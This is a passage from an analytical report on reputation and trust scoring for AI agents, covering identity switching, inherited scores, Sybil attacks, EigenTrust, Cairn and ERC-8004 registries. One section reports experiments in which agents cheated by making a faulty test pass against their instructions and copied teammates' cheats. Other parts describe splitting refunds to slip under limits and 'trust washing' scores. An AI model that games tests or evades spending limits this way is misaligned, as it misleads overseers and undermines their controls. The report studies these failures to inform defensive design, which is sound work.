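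If players cannot change names, a simple rule can sustain cooperation. Each player cooperates with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule last time, and defects against anyone who broke it. A player who breaks the rule gains 1 now but loses 2 in the next period, if still in the game. If new names are free, the player can take the extra 1 and return as a newcomer, with whom everyone cooperates.

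Players could prevent this by all refusing to cooperate forever after a single defection. This would deter defection, but one typing error or one malicious player would end cooperation for everyone. Friedman and Resnick therefore allow for occasional mistakes and study a rule under which newcomers "pay their dues". In a share q of periods, veterans defect against newcomers, who must cooperate anyway. A player who switches to a new name becomes a newcomer and must pay these dues again.

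The dues have to cancel the gain of 1 from defecting. The player is still there in the next period with probability 1 − α, and veterans collect dues in that period with probability q. A player who returns under a new name then loses 2 if paired with a veteran, and 1 if paired with another newcomer, from whom a veteran would have collected dues. In a large group where mistakes are rare, the smallest sufficient q satisfies

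(1 − α) × q × [2(1 − α) + α] = 1, which gives q = 1 / [(1 − α)(2 − α)]

If 10 per cent of players leave in each period, veterans must collect dues in 58 per cent of periods. An honest newcomer then loses 0.05 on average in the first period, instead of gaining 1, and afterwards earns 1.06 per period by collecting dues from others. Over an expected stay of ten periods, a player earns 9.47 instead of 10. The average payoff per period is 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each period, so the loss is about 5 per cent when α is 10 per cent and 11 per cent when α is 20 per cent.

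Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better than this rule when the group is large and mistakes are rare. Under this rule, nobody who has behaved well gains by changing names. Honest newcomers are at a disadvantage because nobody can tell them from a cheat who has just returned under a new name.

The cost is small in this example because one defection gains only as much as one period of cooperation. At the refund desk, a thief could take $5,000, while the supplier earns $10 per period. Dues that cancel that gain would equal 500 periods' income, which few honest suppliers would accept.

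Friedman and Resnick also find that starting newcomers on low stakes is less efficient than having them pay veterans, because low stakes reduce the total value produced, while dues only transfer value from newcomers to veterans. The shop's $50 starting limit has this drawback, since staff must process every larger claim while it applies. A supplier that worked free for its first month would bear a similar cost, but the shop would receive the benefit. Their model leaves out the low limit's main advantage, that it caps what a thief can take.

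The baseline score given to new agents determines how many normal outcomes they need to earn trust. A supplier gains by changing names whenever a new agent would score higher than its present one. Under AGENTCAP's default settings, a single anomaly takes even a perfect score below the 0.8 that new agents receive, so if registration were free, the supplier would gain by changing names after every anomaly. With a baseline of 0.5 and the same update rule, a new agent would need 92 normal outcomes to reach 0.8. An agent that had just dropped from 0.8 to 0.56 would need only 79, so the supplier would keep the old name, at least until a second anomaly took the score to 0.392, below the baseline.

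Under Microsoft's calibration guide, an agent can get a higher score by registering again than by being reinstated. An agent reinstated after quarantine gets 300 points, but one that registers again gets the usual starting score, which is 600 with a verified sponsor. The guide also requires any agent below 300 to undergo an investigation and register again. An agent that falls to 299 and passes the investigation can therefore return at 600, while one that stops at 301 needs 30 days of clean conduct, at 10 points a day, to reach the same score.

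### Making names harder to replace

The simplest remedy is to charge a fee for each new name. If the operator divides the fees equally among the players, honest players on average get their money back, and cheats who buy many names lose money. Friedman and Resnick point out that this gives players a reason to stay just to collect the money, and that those who leave early never recover what they paid.

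If the operator keeps the entry fees, the fees may exclude the wrong people. In the example with 10 per cent turnover, an honest player earns at most 10 in total. If money matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones, a fee of 1.11 is enough to stop a poor player from defecting and buying a new name, but stopping a rich player takes a fee of 111. Poor players will pay no more than 10 to join, so any fee that deters rich players shuts out poor ones.

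A deposit is easier on honest newcomers because they get it back when they leave. At 5 per cent interest, tying up $4,700 costs a supplier $235 a year. But somebody has to decide when the supplier forfeits the money, which Friedman and Resnick consider a drawback on the internet, where people often distrust central authorities. The shop should not decide alone, because it would profit from every decision against the supplier.

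Another approach is to verify who owns the agent and keep a record for that owner. Microsoft's registry can list every agent with the same sponsor, so a shop could check whether it has banned any of them. However, the registration rules reject only duplicate identifiers, not sponsors with a bad history. The sponsor can be any email address with an "@", and Microsoft recommends but does not require verifying it before a score rises above the Standard tier. Hood asks for stronger evidence in the highest identity tier, such as proof that the registrant controls a domain name. That proof shows who is vouching for the agent, but not how many other domains the same party has bought.

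Friedman and Resnick's preferred remedy is for a trusted intermediary to issue each person at most one "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier for a given setting, such as all auctions on one site. Others can then distrust anyone who arrives without one. In the model, this restores nearly full cooperation, and newcomers pay nothing.

The intermediary doesn't need to know which name belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick explain the method with an envelope and carbon paper. The applicant writes a new name on a letter, seals it in the envelope with the carbon paper, and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that this person has not applied before, then signs the unopened envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter. The applicant can now show a certified name that the intermediary has never seen. Software can do the same with encryption keys.

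Ford and Strauss (2008) likewise blame accountability failures on disposable identities rather than anonymity. They propose "pseudonym parties", where each person who attends in person receives one online identity.

These methods count people, but one person can run thousands of agents and one company can set up another. The irreplaceable name would therefore have to belong to the human responsible for the agents. Such a name would also make a wrong verdict much harder to escape, so honest owners would need a way to appeal. Friedman and Resnick note that using one name across more activities makes people more accountable but also links activities they may want to keep separate.

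### Scores passed from creator to child

An agent can also inherit part of its creator's score. If the refund agent created a helper to examine photographs, for example, the helper would start at 0.7 times the refund agent's score under Microsoft's calibration guide.

| Creator's score | Child's starting score | Difference from a new agent with a verified sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 420 | 180 lower |
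| 857 | 600 | None |
| 900 | 630 | 30 higher |
| 1000 | 700 | 100 higher |

A creator with a score above 857 can therefore give a child a higher starting score than a verified human sponsor can. This advantage fades over generations if no agent in the line earns any points. For example, a creator at 1000 would have a grandchild at 490 and a great-grandchild at 343.

A score of 700 is enough for the Trusted tier and, in an ordinary business, for putting software into service. The guide's other limits do little to prevent a child agent from starting at that level. The seven-day observation period applies before a promotion, and starting in the Trusted tier is not a promotion. The cap of 50 points a day applies only to increases after the starting score is set. A child that starts at 630 does face both limits, as does a new agent that starts at 600.

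The factor of 0.7 also doesn't depend on how similar the two agents are. An exact copy of the refund agent, doing the same work, should be as reliable as the original, so 0.7 is too low. A helper with a different prompt and different tools may have nothing in common with its creator, in which case the creator's record is weak evidence of how reliable the helper will be.

Microsoft's identity specification conflicts with the guide by giving every new agent a score of 500, whoever created it. This removes the bonus for children of high-scoring agents but helps children of low-scoring ones. A creator that has dropped to 350 can produce a child at 500. Microsoft calls this "trust washing" and provides a ceiling on the child's score to prevent it, but the ceiling is optional, unset by default, and does not change with the creator's score. Under the specification, the system also returns 500 when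 it cannot look up a score, so an agent at 350 would gain 150 points if its record went missing.

Permissions offer better protection than scores here. A child can receive only named permissions that its parent holds, and by default a line of descent can be at most ten generations long. In Microsoft's example, a parent that can read and write creates a child that can only read. However, a child with a fresh score could still do something its parent no longer can. In an ordinary business, writing data requires a score of 500, so a parent at 350 cannot write, but its child can if the parent still holds the write permission.

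The creator risks little if the child misbehaves. Under the specification's default settings, a violation lowers the scores of agents that have dealt with the offender, but by at most 30 points for every 100 the offender loses. A creator that never deals with its child loses nothing. If a shop combined this rule with the guide's factor of 0.7, a creator at 900 could lose 30 points over a child's theft and still give its next child a starting score of 609. Entering the child's violations in the sponsor's record would close this gap, because the child inherits its creator's sponsor.

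### When the agent behind the name changes

A supplier can change an agent completely without giving it a new identity. Microsoft's identity record has fields for the agent's name, key, sponsor and permissions, but none for its model or prompt, so a gate that relies on this record cannot detect a change to either.

Microsoft does require a detector for sudden changes in behaviour. By default, it compares the agent's actions in the last hour with those in the last 30 days, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

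divergence = sum over all actions of: recent share × ln(recent share / earlier share)

The system raises an alert when the divergence exceeds 0.5. Suppose the refund agent used to pay 90 per cent of claims and refuse 10 per cent, and its new model pays every claim. The divergence is ln(1/0.9), or 0.105, so the system raises no alert. It would raise one only if the old model had refused more than 39 per cent of claims.

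Sato's draft updates a score after four kinds of event, which do not include a change of model. It gives the self-assessment score the longest half-life, 60 days, because Sato considers self-assessment "a stable property of an agent's design", although a supplier can replace that design overnight. Sato warns that an agent with a high score may do badly in a new context, and recommends separate records for different kinds of work. Hood leaves the formula to the issuer but recommends counting time in service in an agent's favour, which would reward an agent that keeps its old identifier but runs a new model. A shop that wants a model change to affect the score therefore has to write that rule itself.

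Suppose the agent has 80 correct refunds and one mistake when the supplier installs a new model. The shop could handle the old record in several ways:

| Rule | Wilson bound on the first day | Highest limit it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Full reset | None | Drafts only |
| Keep a quarter of the record | 0.82 | $50 |
| Re-test on 400 past claims, with no mistakes | 0.99 | $1,000 |

After a full reset, an agent at the bottom of the scale can regain its $50 limit in less than a day by producing 16 flawless drafts, but one at the top needs more than two and a half years to recover its limit. To avoid that delay, a supplier might keep an old model in service even after finding a security flaw in it.

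Keeping a fixed share of the record works badly for agents with long histories. If the agent had handled 8,000 refunds with the same success rate, keeping a quarter of the record would give the new model a bound of 0.98 before it had handled any claims. The shop could avoid this by carrying over at most 20 refunds, which gives a bound of 0.82 however long the old record was.

Re-testing provides evidence about the new model itself. The shop can replay old claims whose outcomes it knows, with the payment tool disconnected, and have a clerk read only the cases where the new model disagrees with the old one. But the old claims include only tricks that people have already used, and a supplier with access to them could tune the model until it passed. The shop could therefore re-test first, carry over a little of the old record, and keep the limit low until the first warehouse verdicts arrive after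 eleven days.

A new prompt or tool should be treated like a new model if it could change the agent's decisions. It is harder to tell when the agent's surroundings have changed, especially when other agents cause the change.

### A record earned alone

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on how much other agents can influence an agent's behavior. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code to suit them, and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

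Most of the experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated in 7 per cent of cases when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file of their teammates' latest submissions. An automatic check labelled submissions "accepted" if they passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a cheating submission labelled "accepted", 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

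The teammates' example explains only part of the rise from 7 to 94 per cent. The team instructions also contained a sentence saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions included this sentence, while team agents with an empty file cheated in 4 of 68 when it was left out. One sentence in a prompt can evidently change an agent's behaviour a great deal, which is a good reason to re-test after small edits.

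Vaid isolated the effect of the example by planting accepted cheats in the file and varying their number:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

gpt-4.1 did better than gpt-5.6-terra when no cheat was visible, but much worse when one was. The first difference could be due to chance, since each group had 78 agents. A shop that chose between them using records from when no cheat was visible could easily pick the one more likely to copy a teammate's cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that this result may depend on the setting, and cites Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), who found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

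A long record can therefore produce a precise trust score for the wrong situation. Suppose an agent works alone on 100 of these problems and cheats on seven, giving it a Wilson bound of 0.86. If it then joins a team whose file contains an accepted cheat, and behaves as Vaid's agents did, it will follow the rule only about 6 per cent of the time. Another thousand problems solved alone would narrow the estimate but not move it closer to 6 per cent. These figures apply only to tasks where honest work fails the test, so they do not mean that the agent would cheat on most ordinary work.

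Catching a cheat afterwards only partly stopped other agents from copying it. When the file recorded that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they arrived before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82 per cent when it was labelled "accepted".

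The effect lasted within a conversation but hardly beyond it. On a new problem with an empty file, 70 per cent of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32 per cent if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Restarting an affected agent may therefore remove most of the problem, provided the shop also cleans up the shared file. The restarted agent should keep its account and its record, or any supplier could use a restart to get rid of a bad score.

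Evidence from real deployments is less clear. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that learned exploits from a shared message board. They probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually easy to influence. Vaid's planted files avoid this problem because the experimenter chose which agents would see a cheat. But all the tasks were programming problems, and nobody has measured how often a first cheat appears and becomes accepted in ordinary office work.

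At a refund desk, an agent with a $50 limit might settle a $90 claim as two refunds of $45, and the system would mark both as correct. Other agents that consult the log of past refunds could learn to do the same. Before adding an agent to a team, the shop could put a split refund like this in a test log and see whether the agent copies it. The shop could also keep a separate trust score for the agent's work alongside other agents, starting again at the $50 limit, and record what the agent had been able to read before each refund.

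## Ratings from other agents and public registries

A test log helps the shop only with agents it can run itself. Suppose it wants to hire an outside agent that checks customers' photographs for signs of editing. The shop has no record of this agent, and a few weeks of trials would cost money. Other businesses have already used it, so the obvious step is to ask them.

Other customers' reports are also useful for agents the shop already knows. If the inspector's supplier installs a worse model, another customer may well notice before the shop does. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* that independent reports can also confirm each other, which one customer's experience cannot do.

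However, a report is weaker evidence than an entry in the shop's own log, because the gate logs events it handled itself, while a report is somebody's claim about an event the reader never saw. Suppose a marketplace publishes a Beta score for each photo inspector. One inspector has 18 good reports and 12 bad ones, for a score of 0.59. If its supplier submits 50 fake good reports, the score rises to 0.84. A better inspector, with 27 good reports and 3 bad ones, scores 0.88, but ten fake bad reports cut that to 0.67, so it now ranks below the worse inspector.

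Collusion is harder to spot than invented customers. Real agents that do honest work for outsiders may also agree to praise one another, so their false reports come from established accounts with good records.

### EigenTrust for three agents

One response is to give more weight to reports from agents that have a good reputation. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003) developed this idea in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* for file-sharing networks, where some members offered corrupted files. Each reputation depends on reports whose weight depends on other reputations, so EigenTrust repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing.

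Take three agents, A, B and C, that buy services from one another. Each subtracts its unsatisfactory dealings with a partner from its satisfactory ones. A gets +6 for B and +2 for C. B gets +4 for A and −2 for C. C gets +3 for each of the others. The algorithm replaces negative numbers with 0 and divides each agent's ratings by their total:

| Rating given by | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
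| A | – | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| B | 1 | – | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |

Every agent now has exactly one unit of trust to give away, so nobody gains influence by claiming a million good dealings. All three start with a score of 1/3. In each round, every agent passes its score on to the others in these proportions:

new A = B + 0.5 × C

new B = 0.75 × A + 0.5 × C

new C = 0.25 × A

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
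| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.458 | 0.417 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.479 | 0.406 | 0.115 |
| Final | 0.471 | 0.412 | 0.118 |

The algorithm gets its name from the final list of scores, which is an eigenvector of the ratings table. In a simulated network of 1,000 members, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

Now suppose that B and C praise only each other. Nobody gives A anything, so its score drops to 0 after one round. B and C then swap scores of 0.583 and 0.417 forever. To prevent this, Kamvar and colleagues have the designer name some agents as trusted in advance, such as the network's founders. These agents receive a fixed share of all trust, a, in every round:

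new score = (1 − a) × trust received from others + a × share of advance trust

With a = 0.2, and A as the only agent trusted in advance, the final scores are:

| Reports | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three report honestly | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| B and C praise only each other | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| The same, but A has no good experience of either | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The scores now settle, and the colluding pair gets nothing if it has never satisfied a trusted agent. But if B and C first do good work for A, they end up with 80 per cent of all trust between them. Kamvar and colleagues warn that agents trusted in advance must not belong to a malicious group. Here A is honest, but the pair still gains trust because A was satisfied with its work. Raising a to 0.5 would cut the pair's share to 50 per cent, but it would also give less weight to everyone's experience.

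In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, EigenTrust reduced the number of bad downloads even when up to 70 per cent of members colluded. EigenTrust is less suitable for a gate because its scores always add up to 1. In a network of 1,000 agents, the average score is 0.001 whether the agents are all excellent or all mediocre, so a fixed threshold such as 0.8 is meaningless. The algorithm also treats B's bad experience with C as if the two had never met. It assumes that an agent that provides good service also reports honestly, although an agent can easily do one without the other.

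### Why copied identities defeat a public score

A reputation system needs advance trust, or something like it, to resist Sybil identities. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric reputation function resists them, except useless ones such as a function that gives every agent the same score. Traupman explains that a function is symmetric if relabelling the agents leaves their reputations unchanged, so the score depends only on the pattern of reports, not on who made them. The Beta mean, eBay's running total and EigenTrust without advance trust are all symmetric.

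In the proof, an attacker copies the whole network. In the example with honest reports, C comes last with a score of 0.118. Suppose C registers three new names, A′, B′ and C′, and has them rate each other exactly as A, B and C do. Swapping each original name with its copy would leave the pattern of reports unchanged, so a symmetric function must give A′ the same score as A. Under EigenTrust both get 0.235, so C now controls an identity that ties for first place.

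The attack works on a network of any size and against any symmetric formula. Weighting the reports more cleverly doesn't help, because the copies would earn the same weights. This assumes that the attacker can create identities and reports freely, which entry fees and once-in-a-lifetime identifiers make harder.

An asymmetric function can avoid the problem by starting from something the attacker can't copy, such as advance trust in A. A′ then gets nothing, because no trust flows from the real half of the network to the copy. But an asymmetric function can still be easy to exploit, as B and C's pact shows. A stronger option is maximum flow, which treats trust like water in pipes and measures how much can flow from the agent asking to the agent it is asking about.

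*Anduin* (2026) applies maximum flow to marketplaces for AI agents, using the amount of each payment as the capacity of a link. Suppose the shop has paid $300 to a translation agent and $100 to a parcel tracker. A furniture dealer has paid the same translation agent $250 and the photo inspector $200. The flow from the shop to the inspector runs through the translation agent and the dealer, and is limited to $200, the smallest payment along that path. A thousand fake customers who have each "paid" the inspector $10,000 add nothing to its score unless they have also bought something from the translation agent or the tracker. Even then, the score cannot exceed $400, the total the shop has paid those two providers.

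Because the system calculates the maximum flow separately for each candidate, a fake customer who spends $200 with the translation agent can support a hundred sham inspectors, each with a score of $200. According to *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, by Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), no single Sybil identity can outscore the attacker under maximum flow, but the total of their scores can grow without limit. *MeritRank* (2022) therefore tries to limit the gain from Sybil identities rather than exclude them. Other defences look for groups that have only a few links to the honest part of a network. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), attacks at the edge of the network can defeat such methods.

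Asymmetric scores are also less convenient. Each buyer sees different numbers, so there is no public score to quote. A buyer that has never paid anyone sees a score of zero for every provider, and an established buyer cannot use the scores to rank providers that have all reached the maximum.

Nookplot, a platform for AI agents, calls its reputation scores "Sybil-resistant". It calculates them from agents' vouches for each other using PageRank, a close relative of EigenTrust, and gives less weight to vouches from accounts with little influence. This would not stop the copying attack by itself, because the copies would have as much influence as the originals. To support its claim, Nookplot would also need to trust some agents in advance or attach a real cost to each identity.

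### Cairn and its simulated attackers

Cairn, a system that Chard and colleagues described in September 2026, publishes scores that are the same for everyone. Agents use it to rate websites, tools and other agents. Ratings range from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless), and each has a weight of 1 if the rater used the service or 0.5 if the rater only inspected it. A small AI model can write the ratings automatically by reading an excerpt of each exchange.

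Cairn adds up the ratings in a Beta score and halves the weight of old ones every three days. It then pulls the result towards 0.5 when there is little evidence:

score = c × Beta mean + (1 − c) × 0.5, where c = n / (n + 3)

Here n is the total weight of the ratings after decay, and c is the confidence, which Cairn reports alongside the score. One rating of 0 for an unknown agent gives a Beta mean of 1/3 and a confidence of 0.25, so the score falls only from 0.5 to 0.458. Ten perfect ratings on the same day raise the score to 0.82, but this doesn't last:

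| Days without new ratings | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 0.29 | 0.56 |

Cairn stops recommending a service when its confidence in that service falls below 0.3, so it drops this agent within nine days. A three-day half-life is very short for work like refunds. A rating submitted on the day of a refund would lose 92 per cent of its weight before the warehouse gave its verdict eleven days later.

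Chard and colleagues tested the formula on simulated agents that chose a partner, used its service and then rated it. They used known types of attack, citing Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru's *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*.

| Behaviour | Quality of its answers | Its ratings of others |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Always right | True |
| Faulty | Right with a fixed probability | True |
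| Persistent liar | Always wrong | True |
| Slanderer | Always wrong | 0 for everyone |
| Colluder | Right only for its own group | 1 for its group, 0 for others |
| Camouflage | Right at first, then always wrong | True |

Each test ran 100 times. The simulation used 5 instead of 3 in the confidence formula, so the live system reacts somewhat faster to new ratings. The scores of faulty agents ended up within 0.017 of their true success rates on average. Cairn caught 95 per cent of camouflaged agents during the simulation and the rest when the simulation ran for longer. Once caught, such an agent received little work and its bad ratings faded. Others then tried it again, and each time they got a few wrong answers before Cairn caught it.

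False blame and collusion did little damage while most raters were honest. When slanderers approached half of the raters, Cairn wrongly flagged nearly all the honest agents. Its detection of colluding groups also collapsed once colluders were no longer a minority.

Cairn's accuracy also depended on how agents used the scores. It identified persistent liars with an F1 of 1.00 when agents chose partners at random, and 0.94 when they favoured partners with high scores. F1 fell to 0.07 when they refused to deal with anyone below a score of 0.5 or a confidence of 0.2, because the refusals cut off the evidence that would have exposed the liars. A gate that refuses low scorers cuts off evidence in the same way. A liar does little harm while nobody uses it, but decay then moves its score back towards a newcomer's. The shop could keep collecting evidence by giving low-scoring agents a few harmless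 test tasks with known answers.

None of the six behaviours involved creating new identities. This is the main gap in the tests, because having many raters gives little protection if one party can register as many as it likes. Cairn limits the effect of each rating, but not the combined effect of one party's ratings. Its formula also treats all raters alike, so Cheng and Friedman's theorem applies to it. Chard and colleagues acknowledge that Sybil attacks remain a fundamental threat.

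In another test of the rating method, an AI model rated three comments from each of 5,000 active agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Its average ratings had almost no correlation with the agents' upvotes (0.03) or "karma", the site's reputation points (0.02). A second model rated 3,306 of the comments and largely agreed with the first (a correlation of 0.85). Popularity on Moltbook is therefore a poor guide to quality as these models judge it. But two models can share the same mistakes, and nobody checked the ratings against the results of real work.

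Bad experiences were also harder to find in Cairn's own records. When Chard and colleagues searched for a task, the service an agent had used for it appeared in the top five results 34 per cent of the time if its ratings were mostly negative, and 72 per cent of the time otherwise. A shop that finds no warnings about a photo inspector should therefore look it up by name.

### The ERC-8004 registries

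Cairn's operators run both its database and its scoring formula. ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain, provides a public place for ratings and leaves the scoring to others. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so no single company can alter or delete its entries.

The standard defines three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and links to a file describing the agent's services. The Reputation Registry stores feedback. The Validation Registry is for independent checks, such as someone repeating the agent's work, but it was not yet in service on the main networks as of May 2026.

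A feedback entry consists of a number and up to two labels, such as "uptime" or "quality", and can link to a file with details. An earlier draft of the standard required the number to be between 0 and 100 and each reviewer to have the agent's permission. The permission rule would have kept out strangers with false complaints, but it would also have let an agent choose who reviewed it. The registries in use have neither rule, so anyone except the agent's owner and authorised operators can post almost any number.

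Whoever uses the feedback must decide which reviewers to believe, which labels to compare and how to combine the numbers. The registry's built-in function returns a plain average, but only for reviewers the caller lists. A shop could therefore take the asymmetric approach by listing only businesses it already deals with. The designers expected other services to rate the reviewers.

### What the registries contained by May 2026

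In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every identity and feedback entry made from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, the three busiest blockchains that use the standard. They also downloaded the linked files and gathered data on fees and payments.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
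| With a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback entries | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Entries with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with feedback from flagged reviewers | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
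| Rated agents with no feedback left after filtering | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one feedback entry | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The second row is the study's closest estimate of the share of agents that work. It counts agents that declare a service, whether or not the service responds, so the true share may be lower. It could also be higher, because some agents with faulty files may work. Reviewers did not seem to mind missing files. On Base, 11,800 of the rated agents, or 41 per cent, had no link to a registration file.

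To find coordinated reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced the first money each reviewer's account received and flagged reviewers whose money came from the same original account. This method can flag innocent people, since unrelated customers of one cryptocurrency exchange may all receive their first money from it. Xiong and colleagues do not mention excluding exchanges. The method can also miss attackers who fund each account from a different source.

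Some individual cases are more convincing. On BSC, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote about three-quarters of all feedback on that blockchain, with 21,863 entries about 312 agents. On Base, one operator used a program on the blockchain to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts were never active again. The main method does not trace money from such programs, so it could not have linked these accounts by itself.

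Among agents that also had other feedback, the entries flagged as coordinated raised agents' average ratings by a median of 11.0 points on Ethereum but lowered them by 9.1 points on BSC and 0.2 points on Base. Fraudsters promoting their own agents would be unlikely to lower those agents' ratings, so much of this feedback may come from platforms that rate agents automatically. Such feedback still doesn't help a shop that wants to learn about independent customers' experiences.

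The pattern on Ethereum looks more like deliberate promotion. There, 81 per cent of rated agents with a valid file and a declared service had feedback from flagged reviewers. For those that also had other feedback, the flagged entries raised their average rating by a median of 15.9 points.

Moving an agent's average across a threshold costs almost nothing. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and ratings cannot exceed 100, the number of perfect ratings needed to reach 90 is

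n × (90 − m) / 10, rounded up

An agent with 20 ratings that average 80 needs 20 more, which cost about 5 cents on Base and $1.10 on Ethereum. The median agent needs only one. On Base, the median agent with traceable payments had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of that one rating. The gain from cheating is large relative to its cost but tiny in dollars, so these figures are weak evidence of how people would attack a market with more money in it.

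The calculation also understates the problem. The registry does not limit ratings to 100, so one extreme entry can move any average to any value. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 entries averaging 99.9, and one more entry of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to 0.

Even honest entries cannot be averaged meaningfully, because they measure different things on different scales. On Base, entries labelled "revenues" have values such as 1,640, while "miner-vouch" entries are always 1 and "trade" entries are always 0. An agent with a perfect rating of 100 and one "trade" entry would average 50. On Ethereum, some reviewers use "review" for a score out of 5 and others for a score out of 100.

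Xiong and colleagues recommend a fixed scale for each label, a median instead of an average, limits on each reviewer's influence, verified evidence of a real transaction, and a cost for feedback that rises with what is at stake. They did not test these changes. A median would keep a single extreme entry from distorting the score, but it fails once about half the entries are false, and flagged reviewers wrote over 90 per cent of the feedback on BSC and Base.

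Proof of payment is weak evidence that a rating is genuine. The registry does not check it, and on Base 92.6 per cent of entries that claimed a payment came from flagged reviewers, the same share as for entries that claimed none. Even a verified payment may only show that a supplier paid its own agent and got the money back, minus fees. Payments are better evidence when they can be traced to a business the shop already knows, as in *Anduin*.

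### Carrying a score from one system to another

An agent's reputation on one blockchain is a poor predictor of its reputation on another. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with feedback on both BSC and Base, and their scores on the two were almost uncorrelated (0.05). Hood's AGTP-TRUST draft (version 03, October 2026) proposes a standard way for an issuer to date, sign and publish a score so that other systems can use it.

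The issuer puts the score, a number from 0 to 1, and the time it was calculated in the agent's identity document, then signs the document. Before using the score, the shop must check the signature, the score's range and age, and whether it recognises the issuer. It must ignore a score without a time, but the rest of the document stays valid. The signature covers both the score and the time, so nobody can put a new date on an old score without the issuer's key.

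Hood recommends a maximum age for each kind of action:

| Action | Maximum age of the score |
|---|---|
| Reading or looking something up | 24 hours |
| Running a task with no outside effect | 1 hour |
| Writing data or making another outside change | 5 minutes |
| Delegating to another agent with elevated authority | 1 minute |
| Purchases and payments | 30 seconds |

These limits do not fit the draft's advice that issuers update the scores of agents that make payments at least every five minutes. If an issuer updated a score exactly every five minutes, it would be fresh enough for a payment only 10 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, the shop would have to refuse the payment, accept an older score or decide without one.

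A recently calculated score may also be based on old evidence. An issuer could recalculate the refund agent's score every 30 seconds, but the warehouse would still take eleven days to discover a wrong refund. The limit is useful mainly when an issuer has just lowered a score, because it stops the agent from presenting the old one.

The draft leaves the formula to each issuer, so two issuers could sign very different scores for the same record. For the refund agent, one could sign the Beta mean and the other AGENTCAP's score. Hood recommends that issuers publish their method, but also describes the formula as their intellectual property and a competitive advantage, which would give them a reason to publish as little as possible.

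### How far the comparison with credit bureaus holds

Hood models the scheme on credit bureaus such as Experian and Equifax. These bureaus collect evidence about a person from many sources, calculate a score and supply it to lenders, who decide which bureau to believe. Hood invites the bureaus to score agents too. The comparison works well for the format, since lenders manage with several bureaus that disagree and do not publish their formulas.

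The comparison with credit reporting works less well for the evidence behind ratings. A lender that reports a missed payment has usually lent the borrower money, but almost no feedback on the ERC-8004 registries comes with proof that the reviewer used the agent. An agent's supplier may also be able to register it again under a new name or change its model under the old one, whereas a borrower cannot easily get a new national identity number. Hood's draft offers stronger identity checks, but it leaves ratings by other agents for later work, so it does not yet address false praise or false blame.

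Lenders can also test a credit score, which predicts repayment, by checking whether borrowers with high scores repay more often. Hood defines only three points on the trust scale: 0 for no trust, 0.5 for neutral and 1 for maximum trust. A score of 0.78 doesn't predict any particular outcome, so nobody can show that it is wrong. Hood lists procedures for disputes and corrections among the credit bureaus' strengths, but the draft doesn't provide any for agents.

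The shop can find out what an issuer's scores mean by testing them. It could have several agents with different scores from that issuer draft decisions on old claims, then compare each agent's score with its share of correct drafts. If agents above 0.8 do no better than agents at 0.6, the shop should ignore that issuer. If they do better, a high score is a good reason to choose an agent for a trial, but the agent should still start with the $50 limit.

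## How the update rule changes what agents do

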